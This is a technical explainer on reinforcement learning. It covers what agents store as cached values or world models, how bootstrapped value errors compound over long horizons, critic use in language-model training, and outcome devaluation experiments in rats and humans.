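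For the grid with 25 cells and four moves, the different kinds of storage compare as follows.

| What the agent stores | Numbers or entries | What it can read off | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare habit | 25 actions | What to do | How good it is and what follows |
| Cached action values | 100 | How good each action is | Which rewards, when and by what route |
| Action values for two reward types | 200 | How good each action is for each type | When and by what route |
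| Successor representation | 625 | Discounted visits to each cell under the policy | What the visits are worth, and where other policies lead |
| One-step model | 2,500 probabilities and 100 rewards | What each action leads to next | Long-run value, until the agent calculates it |

### What an agent with many goals must have learned

Each of these agents has one policy. An agent that can pursue many goals needs a different policy for each, so it must have learned much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone is enough to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

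The formal setting is an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and chooses actions without randomness. It also receives a goal as input. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, or to be in a certain state on the next step. The agent must also handle sequences of such goals and choices between sequences. The depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

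The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever releases a pellet with a probability of 0.7, which we don't know. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve by moving left and then getting at most six pellets from ten presses, or by moving right and then getting more than six. The probability of getting more than six is about 65%, so the best first move is right. We then raise the limit to seven. The probability of getting more than seven is only about 38%, so the best first move is now left. The agent's choice switches when the limit reaches seven out of ten, so we estimate the probability as 0.7. This procedure uses only the agent's choices, and it works for every transition in the environment.

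The reconstructed probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent fails on 10% of goals of depth 101. If it fails on 90% of them, the bound rises to about 0.22, but at the same failure rate on goals of depth 1,001, it is again about 0.07. An agent that usually fails must therefore still have learned a lot if it succeeds often enough at very long tasks. Relative to the transition's probability, the bound is weakest for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent can be quite wrong about unlikely events.

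The theorem makes the strong assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

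The result does not extend to agents that care only about immediate outcomes. An agent can be optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states on the next step", and its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that is optimal whatever the probability in question is. A world model becomes necessary only when goals extend over several steps.

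Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as they fail less than half the time. Above that limit, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin, and we would learn nothing from its answers. Cifuentes also shows that choices between two sequences are enough, so the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

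The extension to partial observability, where the agent doesn't see the full state, is less surprising than it sounds because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that gets the same observation everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. Cifuentes adds that the proof assumes no penalty for delay, and that adding one might make the result false. This matters for TD agents because a discount factor below 1 penalizes delay.

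Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles partial observability differently, using tests that refer to observations. Competent agents need a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, but we may not be able to recover the hidden transition probabilities from the tests, which fits Cifuentes's caveat. Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the tested goals, which is closer to how people measure real systems. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers each transition separately and provides an algorithm that checks whether an agent is competent enough at the relevant goals for us to trust the estimate for that transition.

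### Why one fixed reward is not enough

None of these theorems applies to an ordinary Q-learner trained on a single reward, because it has only one goal. Short-sightedness isn't the reason, since its discount factor is 0.999. We can't offer it bets, because it has no input for a goal. In the grid, we can observe only which of four moves it makes in each of 25 cells. Internally, it stores 100 numbers, one for each move in each cell.

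No procedure can always reconstruct the world from the table of values. For example, one lever might always release a coin worth 1, while another releases a coin worth 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both have the same expected reward, so two agents, each fully trained on one of the levers, have the same table and the same policy. Any method of reconstructing the world from the table would give the same answer for both levers, and would be wrong about at least one.

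If asked to bet on whether ten presses will yield more than seven coins, a competent agent at the first lever bets that they will, and a competent agent at the second bets that they won't. The single reward did not require either agent to learn this difference. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

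What counts as one reward, however, depends on how the designer sets up the task. Suppose the state includes a written instruction and the agent gets a reward of 1 for carrying it out. This is formally a single reward function, and the agent can learn its values by temporal-difference learning, but each stored value now depends on the instruction. If the agent becomes competent at a wide enough range of instructions, and the other assumptions hold, its policy contains a recoverable model. The theorems require this breadth of tasks but no particular training method.

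Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy encodes a recoverable model, and they say explicitly that the agent may not plan with it. A neural network trained on one reward may also learn more about its environment than that reward requires, and researchers have found signs of plans inside some networks trained without a model. The theorems can't rule this out, because they establish only what an agent must have learned.

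## How many steps ahead cached values stay accurate

The values in the last section had converged, so they were correct for the agent's policy. In large systems, values rarely converge. With a discount factor of 0.999, the objective extends about 1,000 steps ahead, but a stored value reflects a reward that far away only if training has carried the information back through all those steps undistorted.

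### How errors build up

In the row of five states, the target for each state is 0.9 times the estimate for the next. If V(s5) settled at 1.1 instead of 1, V(s4) would settle at 0.99 instead of 0.9, and V(s1) at 0.722 instead of 0.656. A single error like this shrinks as it passes back to earlier states. Errors do more harm when every estimate adds its own, as happens when a neural network can't fit its targets exactly.

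Suppose each estimate ends up too high by a small amount ε compared with its target. The error in a state is then ε, plus γ times the error in the next state, which itself contains an ε, and so on. Over a long chain this adds up to

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the values far from the end are wrong by 100ε, even though the TD error is only ε in size at every step. The TD error stays small because it compares each estimate with the next estimate, not with the true value.

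Errors with random signs partly cancel. Song, Park and Lee (2026) prove in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* that if each update adds zero-mean random noise with variance at most σ², the expected squared error eventually stays below σ²/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, that is a typical error of about 7σ, far less than the 100-fold growth possible when errors all have the same sign. The difference matters a great deal because Q-learning biases errors upwards.

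Q-learning overestimates values because its target takes the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, it averages nearly 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the maximum tends to select one that is too high. Q-learning then uses this inflated value in the target for an earlier state, where it takes another maximum.

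An agent still acting in its environment corrects some of this overestimation, because it tries the overrated action and gets a disappointing result. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, can't try the action and so can't correct its estimate this way. Double Q-learning, a common partial remedy, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. An overestimate in the first set then inflates the value only if the second set shares it.

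### How estimates can diverge

Errors of this kind level off at some size, but they may never do so when bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are combined (the "deadly triad"). Sutton and Barto give an example in which a single adjustable weight, w, determines the estimated values of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and there is no reward anywhere, so the correct weight is w = 0.

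Let w start at 10, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first state has a value of 10 and its target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the update raises w to 10.98. But the update also raises the second state's value to 21.96, which moves the target further away. Each update increases w by about 10%, so w grows without limit.

All three ingredients are necessary. If each state had its own entry in a table, raising the first value wouldn't change the second, and the first would catch up. If the agent used the actual return instead of bootstrapping, the target would be 0. And if it learned only from its own complete episodes, it would update the second state as often as the first. If the episode ends there with no reward, the second update cuts w by 40%, which more than cancels the 10% increase. Off-policy data can contain the first step repeatedly without the second. Practical systems usually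 take their targets from an older copy of the network, which slows this feedback but doesn't remove it.

### One billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data alone would fix the problem, using offline datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. The four simulated robot tasks were moving eight cubes to given positions, solving two button puzzles in the style of the game Lights Out, one with 20 buttons and one with 24, and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. The agent received a goal as part of its input and had to reach it in as few steps as possible. The discount factor was 0.999.

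Park and colleagues made everything else easy. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the test goals resembled situations in the data. The same standard methods did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on data from the same scripts, so the recordings were probably good enough to learn from.

Of the four standard methods, flow BC imitates the recorded actions and learns no values. CRL learns values from what happened later in each recording, without bootstrapping. IQL and SAC+BC bootstrap one step at a time. The table also includes three methods that shorten the chain of decisions or of estimates. It shows how often each method reached its goal after training on 1 billion transitions.

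| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CRL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Two-level flow BC | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

On the 20-button puzzle, IQL scored 20% with 10 million transitions and 19% with 1 billion. It reached one of the five test goals nearly every time and never reached the other four, so a hundred times more data did not help it reach more of the goals.

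Larger networks didn't fix this either. SAC+BC with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the default size, took eight days to train. It did somewhat better on some tasks but still failed with the cubes. Park and colleagues also tried transformers, other learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

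Bootstrapping can't be the whole explanation, because flow BC and CRL don't bootstrap and they failed with the cubes too. Park and colleagues suggest a second problem, which is that the right action for a distant goal depends on the goal in such a complicated way that a single policy has trouble learning it, even from perfect values. The results fit this explanation. Using n-step targets, which changes only how the agent learns values, more than quadrupled SAC+BC's score on the smaller puzzle but didn't help with the cubes. Splitting the policy into two levels, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that heads for it, helped with the cubes even when the agent learned no values.

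SHARSA does both, and it was the only approach with substantial success on all four tasks. But it is less simple than using cached action values alone. When it acts, it generates 32 candidate subgoals, modelled on states that appear 25 or 50 steps later in the recordings, and heads for the one with the highest value. This is close to lookahead, although SHARSA does not simulate the path to any subgoal.

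### The combination lock

The robot tasks are too complicated for anyone to know the true values, so Park and colleagues also built a task that makes them obvious. The task is a combination lock, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end, with no discounting, so the true value of the correct action is minus the number of steps remaining.

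One version of DQN trained with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. Each had data that covered the whole chain evenly, in the form that suited it best. As the chain got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster.

The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger Q errors, the differences between the learned and the true values. Its Q errors also grew with distance from the end of the chain, as we would expect if small errors pile up from one estimate to the next. Both versions used double Q-learning, which did not prevent this growth. Larger networks and lower learning rates brought little or no improvement.

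The lock is also a hard test because the agent must detect a small difference in value where its errors are largest. In the first state of the longest chain, the correct action has a value of −4,095 and the wrong one −4,096. TD-Gammon could play well despite inaccurate values because it compared similar positions, whose errors largely cancelled. The lock's states are in random order, so a network's errors are less likely to be similar for neighbouring states.

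Park and colleagues admit that a very large network with a very low learning rate might solve the long chains with one-step targets. Their experiments show that one-step learning scales badly with distance, but do not establish a number of steps beyond which it must fail.

### Shortening the chain, and what it costs

Most of the remedies from 2025 and 2026 make each link in the chain of estimates longer, so that there are fewer links. If a target contains h real rewards before it falls back on an estimate, the next error in the chain is multiplied by γʰ instead of γ. The errors then add up to

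ε + γʰε + γ²ʰε + … = ε / (1 − γʰ)

With γ = 0.99 and h = 10, γʰ is about 0.904, so the factor is 1/0.096, or about 10.5, instead of 100.

| Steps per link, h | Error factor, γ = 0.99 | Error factor, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 |

These figures assume that each link, however long, adds the same error in the same direction. If the errors are random and independent, the bound from Song and colleagues implies that the error falls by less, from about 7σ to 2.3σ at γ = 0.99 and h = 10.

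The simplest way to make each update span more steps is to use n-step targets, but these include whatever the recorded agent did next. Suppose that in the row of five states the agent went on from s1 and then took a worthless exit at s3. The three-step target for going on from s1 is 0, even though going on was right and the mistake came later. A one-step target would not include the mistake. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) found that n-step learning got worse in the giant humanoid maze as n increased.

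Action chunking avoids this by valuing a whole sequence of h actions at once, so a bad third action in a recorded sequence lowers the value of that sequence and not of its first action in general. However, the values assume the agent will carry out the sequence without reacting to anything on the way. If the environment is unpredictable, the best such sequence may earn less reward than reacting at every step. There are also many more options to evaluate. With four possible moves, for example, there are over a million different sequences of ten.

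Song and colleagues therefore train two critics. One estimates the value of action chunks. The other estimates the value of single actions using ordinary one-step targets, and is also trained to bring its estimates closer to the first critic's. After training, the agent uses only the single-action policy, so it can still react at every step. This method requires a second critic and a second policy during training, and the single-action critic picks up some of the chunk critic's mistakes.

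Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer recordings only as a check. The best possible return from a state is at least as high as the return from taking any particular sequence of actions and then acting optimally. If a recording collected a return of 3 over five steps and ended in a state worth 10, the value of its first action should be at least 3 + 10γ⁵. Training raises the estimate if it is below that minimum and otherwise leaves it alone, so a recording full of mistakes only sets a low one. A matching rule lowers later estimates that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones.

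This needs no extra network and little extra computing time. However, the inequality holds for average returns, and the method applies it to single recorded runs, so in a highly random environment one lucky run can push an estimate above its true value.

Value stitching lets the length of each link vary. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, train a function G(s, s′, k) to estimate the reward collected on the way from s to s′ in exactly k steps. The target for s is then the highest available value of

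G(s, s′, k) + γᵏV(s′)

over the later states s′ and numbers of steps k that a second learned policy proposes. The agent can join a good stretch of one recording to a good stretch of another, and can use short links where a single decision matters. On 50 simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat methods with fixed links, with the largest gains on long and complex tasks.

This method requires an additional function and an additional policy, both of which can be wrong. The target also takes a maximum over estimates again, which makes overestimation more likely. In an unpredictable environment, the method picks the best state the agent might reach, so it could treat a lucky outcome as one the agent can choose.

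### Language models mostly learn from the final score

Published reinforcement learning methods for large language models make little use of long chains of bootstrapped estimates, although these problems seem likely to arise in that setting. The model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. An answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens, usually with a single reward at the end and no discounting.

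Many reinforcement learning methods for language models use no critic. In GRPO, the best-known of these methods, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct answer then gets a credit of +0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before a rescaling step. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO. Hu, Zhang and colleagues have since trained a 30-billion-parameter model without a critic, using only one answer per prompt (*FlashREINFORCE*, 2026).

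Critics have partly come back into use in 2026, mainly for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic-based method that developers used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In the paper's experiments, though, the critic learned from final scores with λ = 1, so its targets contained no bootstrapping.

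Wei and colleagues used bootstrapping only lightly, and only when using the critic's estimates to assign credit to the model's tokens. They calculate that with this setting, the actual final score keeps about half the weight even for the first token of a long answer. When they removed the remaining bootstrapping in simple control tasks, scores barely changed.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) show in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* why developers avoid bootstrapped targets for the critic. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With λ = 0.99, the critic soon matched its targets almost perfectly, but the model's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so matching them was weak evidence that its predictions were accurate, as with the small TD errors in the combination lock. Training became more stable when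 the critic learned from the final score instead.

Training a critic on final scores doesn't guarantee accurate values either. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at several points in an answer by having the model finish it many times from each one. These values often jumped when the model took a good or bad step, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Every token in an answer has the same target, so varying the predictions within an answer adds to the critic's error on it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still give the lowest average error across many answers, but in practice the critic missed much of their variation. Training it on only three widely spaced tokens per answer made it more accurate.

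Whether a critic helps depends on how much data each update uses. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues generally found that critics helped with small batches and that GRPO caught up with larger ones. For agents working in a computer terminal, the critic-based versions led by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and all methods tied at 2,048, though each setting was trained only once. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a simplified version of the GLM-5.2 method, without its pretrained critic, beat GRPO on tasks with many steps but lost to it on single-answer reasoning.

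We can therefore learn little from the evidence on one-step bootstrapping about how far ahead language models can act well. Another reason long tasks are hard to learn from a final score is that one number has to serve as feedback on thousands of tokens, most of which may not have affected it. In a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues found that the noise-to-signal ratio of GRPO's updates grew from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 steps to 200.

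A language model also doesn't normally choose its next token by comparing cached values. If its training used a critic, developers discard it afterwards, and the model acts from its policy alone, like the actor in the row of five states after we deleted its critic. Training can still favour an early token because of a result thousands of tokens later. So findings about the accuracy of stored values mostly don't apply to language models, though we can still ask what their policies have learned from distant outcomes. This conclusion rests on published methods, and companies that keep theirs secret may do things differently.

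## What happens when the reward changes

If a reward changes after training, cached values stay the same until new experience corrects them, and the correction takes longest to reach the choices furthest from the reward.

In the row of five states, the trained agent stores 0.656 for continuing from s1, so it passes up the early reward of 0.5. Suppose the reward for leaving s5 drops from 1 to 0.2. We repeatedly place the agent in s5 and let it leave until V(s5) settles at 0.2. Then we put it back in s1. This is a test of reward revaluation, in which a reward changes and the agent must adjust an earlier choice without repeating the whole path.

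The agent still goes on, although doing so is now worth only 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or 0.131. The stored value is still 0.656 because the agent never passed through s1 while learning about the new reward.

The agent has to walk the row to correct the mistake. With TD(0) and a learning rate of 0.5, the lower value moves back one state per pass, just as the original reward did.

| After pass | Going on from s1 | V(s2) | V(s3) | V(s4) |
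|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.648 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.486 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.547 | 0.365 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.476 | 0.346 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Correct values | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.180 |

The value of going on doesn't change until the fourth pass. On the sixth it falls below 0.5, to 0.476, and from then on the agent takes the early reward. Without the extra practice in s5, the agent would need eight passes to make this switch.

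The agent recovers because it overestimates the exit's reward, so it keeps going down the row and getting less than it predicted. An underestimate can last forever, because an agent that always took the 0.5 reward would never reach the exit and so could not learn that the exit's reward had gone back to 1.

An agent with a successor representation chooses correctly at once. Its expected visits haven't changed, so it multiplies the 0.656 discounted visits to s5 by the new reward of 0.2 and gets 0.131. An agent with a one-step model gets the same number by working through the row one state at a time. Dyna-Q could also choose correctly if it replayed enough remembered steps between its practice in s5 and its return to s1. So the right choice in s1 rules out plain cached values, but it doesn't prove that the agent looked ahead when it chose.

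### Agents that have stopped learning

The table assumes that the agent keeps learning. Developers often stop training a network before they deploy it, and its weights then stay fixed. If we had frozen the agent before the exit changed, it would always continue from s1 and collect 0.2 each time. The reward at the exit would be 0.8 below the stored value of s5, but this error would not change the agent's stored values.

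The frozen agent and the learning one both go on from s1 in each of those first six passes. Their choices differ only later, so we can't tell from a single test right after a change whether an agent will ever adapt.

A frozen agent can still respond to a change that appears in its input. Suppose a sign in s1 displays the reward at the exit, and the designer varied this reward during training. The agent will have learned one value for s1 when the sign shows 1 and another when it shows 0.2, so it switches between them as soon as the sign changes, without new learning. An animal's hunger could work in the same way, if the animal had learned one set of values when hungry and another when full.

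### Devaluing a rat's food

Psychologists have long run a version of this test on rats. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed it in the early 1980s, and it is known as outcome devaluation. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, which it collects from a tray.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after eating them.
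3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers any food.

Experimenters withhold food in the last stage because the rat could learn from it. If a press delivered a pellet that now disgusted the rat, ordinary temporal-difference learning could lower the value of pressing within a few trials. Without pellets, the rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Rats also press less when no food arrives, even if the food was never devalued, so experimenters compare the rats with others whose food was not devalued, or compare two actions of the same rat.

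A rat that relied only on cached values would press the lever as much as it did before the reward changed. Daw and colleagues tried to explain why rats do this only sometimes.

| Training | Action | Less responding after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Pressing the lever | Yes |
| Extensive, one action and one food | Pressing the lever | No |
| Extensive, two actions and two foods | Pressing a lever or pulling a chain | Yes |
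| Extensive | Going to the food tray | Yes, on weaker evidence |

The evidence on the food tray is weaker because the effect in the main experiment was significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of rats, two of which had brain lesions.

Brain damage can produce either pattern. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, keep adjusting to devaluation no matter how long they train. Those with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, fail to adjust even after only moderate training. This suggests that rats have two systems for choosing actions, each of which can control behavior when the other is damaged.

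Dickinson and fellow psychologist Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) uses these criteria to organize decades of experiments. Devaluation tests whether the animal's current desire for the outcome affects the action, which is possible only if the animal connects the action with the outcome. Contingency degradation tests that connection by giving the food whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less.

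Neither criterion requires the animal to simulate a future. The agent with a successor representation would pass the devaluation test with one multiplication per state. Passing therefore shows that a choice depends on the present worth of a particular outcome, which a cached value cannot track. It does not show how the animal arrives at the choice.

### Why caching might win control

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain has one controller that searches a tree of outcomes and another that uses cached values, and that it relies on whichever has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true average reward. If an animal knows that a lever has exactly a one-half chance of giving a reward, the lever's value isn't uncertain in this sense.

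The two controllers' value estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, because one new observation immediately affects the values of all the actions that lead to it. But the brain may make errors at each step of the search, and these build up with depth. Cached values avoid these errors, but they are less reliable at first because new information spreads through them one state at a time.

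Early in training, tree search is therefore more certain than the cached values. With practice, the cached values improve, and for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, they become more certain than search. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so search remains more certain there. It also remains more certain when there are two actions and two foods, because the rat has less experience of each. Daw and colleagues assume that the world may change and that old observations gradually lose their relevance, so in these cases even endless training doesn't make the cached values as certain as search.

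Their simulations reproduced all four results in the table. This is limited support for the account, because they were fitting a pattern of yes and no answers, not precise response rates, and the switch to caching depends on how much error they assumed per step of search. But the account gives habits a sensible purpose. Both controllers pursue the same reward, and caching takes over where it is likely to be more accurate.

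Persistent pressing isn't always a sign of caching, though. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some then ate until they were full. When pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it did produce food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. On the usual reading, they knew that the lever produced food, but they had only eaten that food when hungry and hadn't yet learned that it was worth little to them when full. Rats that have eaten their fill of the pellets themselves have already experienced the pellets when full.

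An agent whose model predicts the next state perfectly can still choose wrongly if the model contains an outdated reward. Daw and colleagues explain the finding differently, proposing that tasting the food makes tree search more certain and therefore more likely to control the rat's behavior in place of cached values. If they are right, rats with a damaged caching system shouldn't need to taste the food.

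Other experiments come closer to showing that rats use cached values. In one that Rigoli reviews, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, and the experimenters then made the sugar water unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats still pressed a new lever that did nothing except turn on the cue. In another, rats learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then, with no food given, that a tone predicted the cue. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone.

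The tone resembled s1 in the row of five states. It had become attractive through an intermediate signal and stayed attractive after the food lost its value. A pure cache would have kept the visual cue attractive too, so the rats seem to have used information about the food for the visual cue, which was nearer to it, but not for the tone.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

The shift from adjusting to not adjusting has been hard to find in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people trained for either one day or three, pressing keys to earn two snacks. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

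*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to find such an effect. Two of the experiments used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. More practice didn't make the students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the wrist that was now safe.

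Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's task with more than 300 people, using a preregistered analysis. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports no significant effect of training length at any site. On average, both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten. A later exploratory analysis suggested that people with little stress became more habitual with training, while highly stressed people were habitual from the start.

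Many participants hardly adjusted, which could mean that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that these people simply still wanted the snack. Participants could save the snacks they earned during the test for later. The researchers therefore used money instead, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss.

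Of their 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted. The share was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the reverse of what the habit account predicts. The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar relationship when they reanalyzed data from the four laboratories and from another replication, although they hadn't preregistered these extra analyses. At least some of the people who appeared to act out of habit seem to have chosen the outcome because they still valued it or hadn't understood that it was now a loss.

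Contingency degradation may not help either, to judge by a preprint titled *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*.

These results don't show that people lack cached values. A temporal-difference learner doesn't respond to devaluation after one day of training or after three, so the predicted change with practice comes from the idea that two systems compete, not from caching alone. Because Tricomi's task had two actions and two rewards, the account by Daw and colleagues arguably predicts that people should keep adjusting, as the rats with two foods did. The comparison isn't exact, because the screen showed people which key to press, so they didn't choose freely between the two.

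Experiments with time pressure give clearer results. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people made the old, practiced response when they had to act very quickly, but the correct one when they had longer to prepare. Using a stored response is faster than working out the right one, so a person may be able to do both and use the stored response only when rushed. However, the fast response could also be a bare habit with no value attached, and these experiments don't distinguish that from a response based on stored values.

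### A salt cue that rats suddenly liked

The rats in Balleine's experiment had to taste the food in their new state before they changed their behavior. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where rats didn't need to. When one metal lever slid into the cage, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press the levers. They soon learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

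After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared again without any salt, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior towards the sugar lever and the third lever hardly changed. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

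A single cached value can't explain this. Every experience the rats had with the lever was bad, so its value should have been negative and stayed negative until they tasted salt again and liked it. They also couldn't have stored a second set of values for salt hunger, as the agent did when it learned what to do for each sign.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It adjusts a learned value according to the animal's present bodily state:

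Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is the cue's present attraction, r is what the animal learned about the reward, and κ (kappa) describes the animal's bodily state. In the state the animal trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value applies unchanged. Suppose a cue has a learned value of −1 and whatever follows it has a value of 0. If κ rises to about 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, and the cue's value becomes +1 without further learning.

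Salt hunger made the salt lever more attractive but not the other two, so κ must apply only to cues for salt. The rat must therefore have stored something about what each lever predicts, as well as the lever's value. Robinson and Berridge describe this as a memory of the salty taste and accept that it is a kind of model. The model may be very shallow, since the salt followed the lever directly and the rats had no sequence of actions to work out.

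Evidence on actions is less consistent. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had pressed for the salt solution pressed more, even though no solution came. Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived of salt. They suggest that a lever closely associated with salt can itself become attractive, and that the rat may press it for that reason rather than because it expects pressing to produce salt.

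### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues propose an agent that learns a separate value for each type of reward. It can reproduce the salt result by changing only the weight it gives to salt. If the salt arrives one step after the lever and the discount factor is 0.9, the lever's salt value is 0.9. While salt is unpleasant, its weight might be −1, which gives the lever a total value of −0.9. When the body needs salt, the weight becomes +1 and the total becomes +0.9.

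For this to work, the animal must keep track of salt before it needs any. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution has built in a separate value for salt because salt is so important to the body. To match other experiments, they also had to assume that animals learn faster about rewards they currently need. The rats with the salt lever learned well enough without needing salt.

In their six-by-six grid, where only one type of reward was valuable at a time, this agent and one with a successor representation both adapted quickly when the valuable type changed. Both still needed some retraining because their estimates were imperfect. The ordinary temporal-difference agent had to relearn its values after every change.

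Separate values let an agent respond immediately to a change in what it needs, but not to a change in how much of it a particular place provides. Suppose that in the row of five states, the exit provides food and the early reward is water. If food becomes worth a fifth as much to the agent, the value of going on falls at once from 0.656 to 0.131, and the agent takes the water. But if the exit simply holds less food than before, the agent's need for food hasn't changed, so the weight on food stays the same and the agent still has to walk the row six times.

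### Brain signals after devaluation

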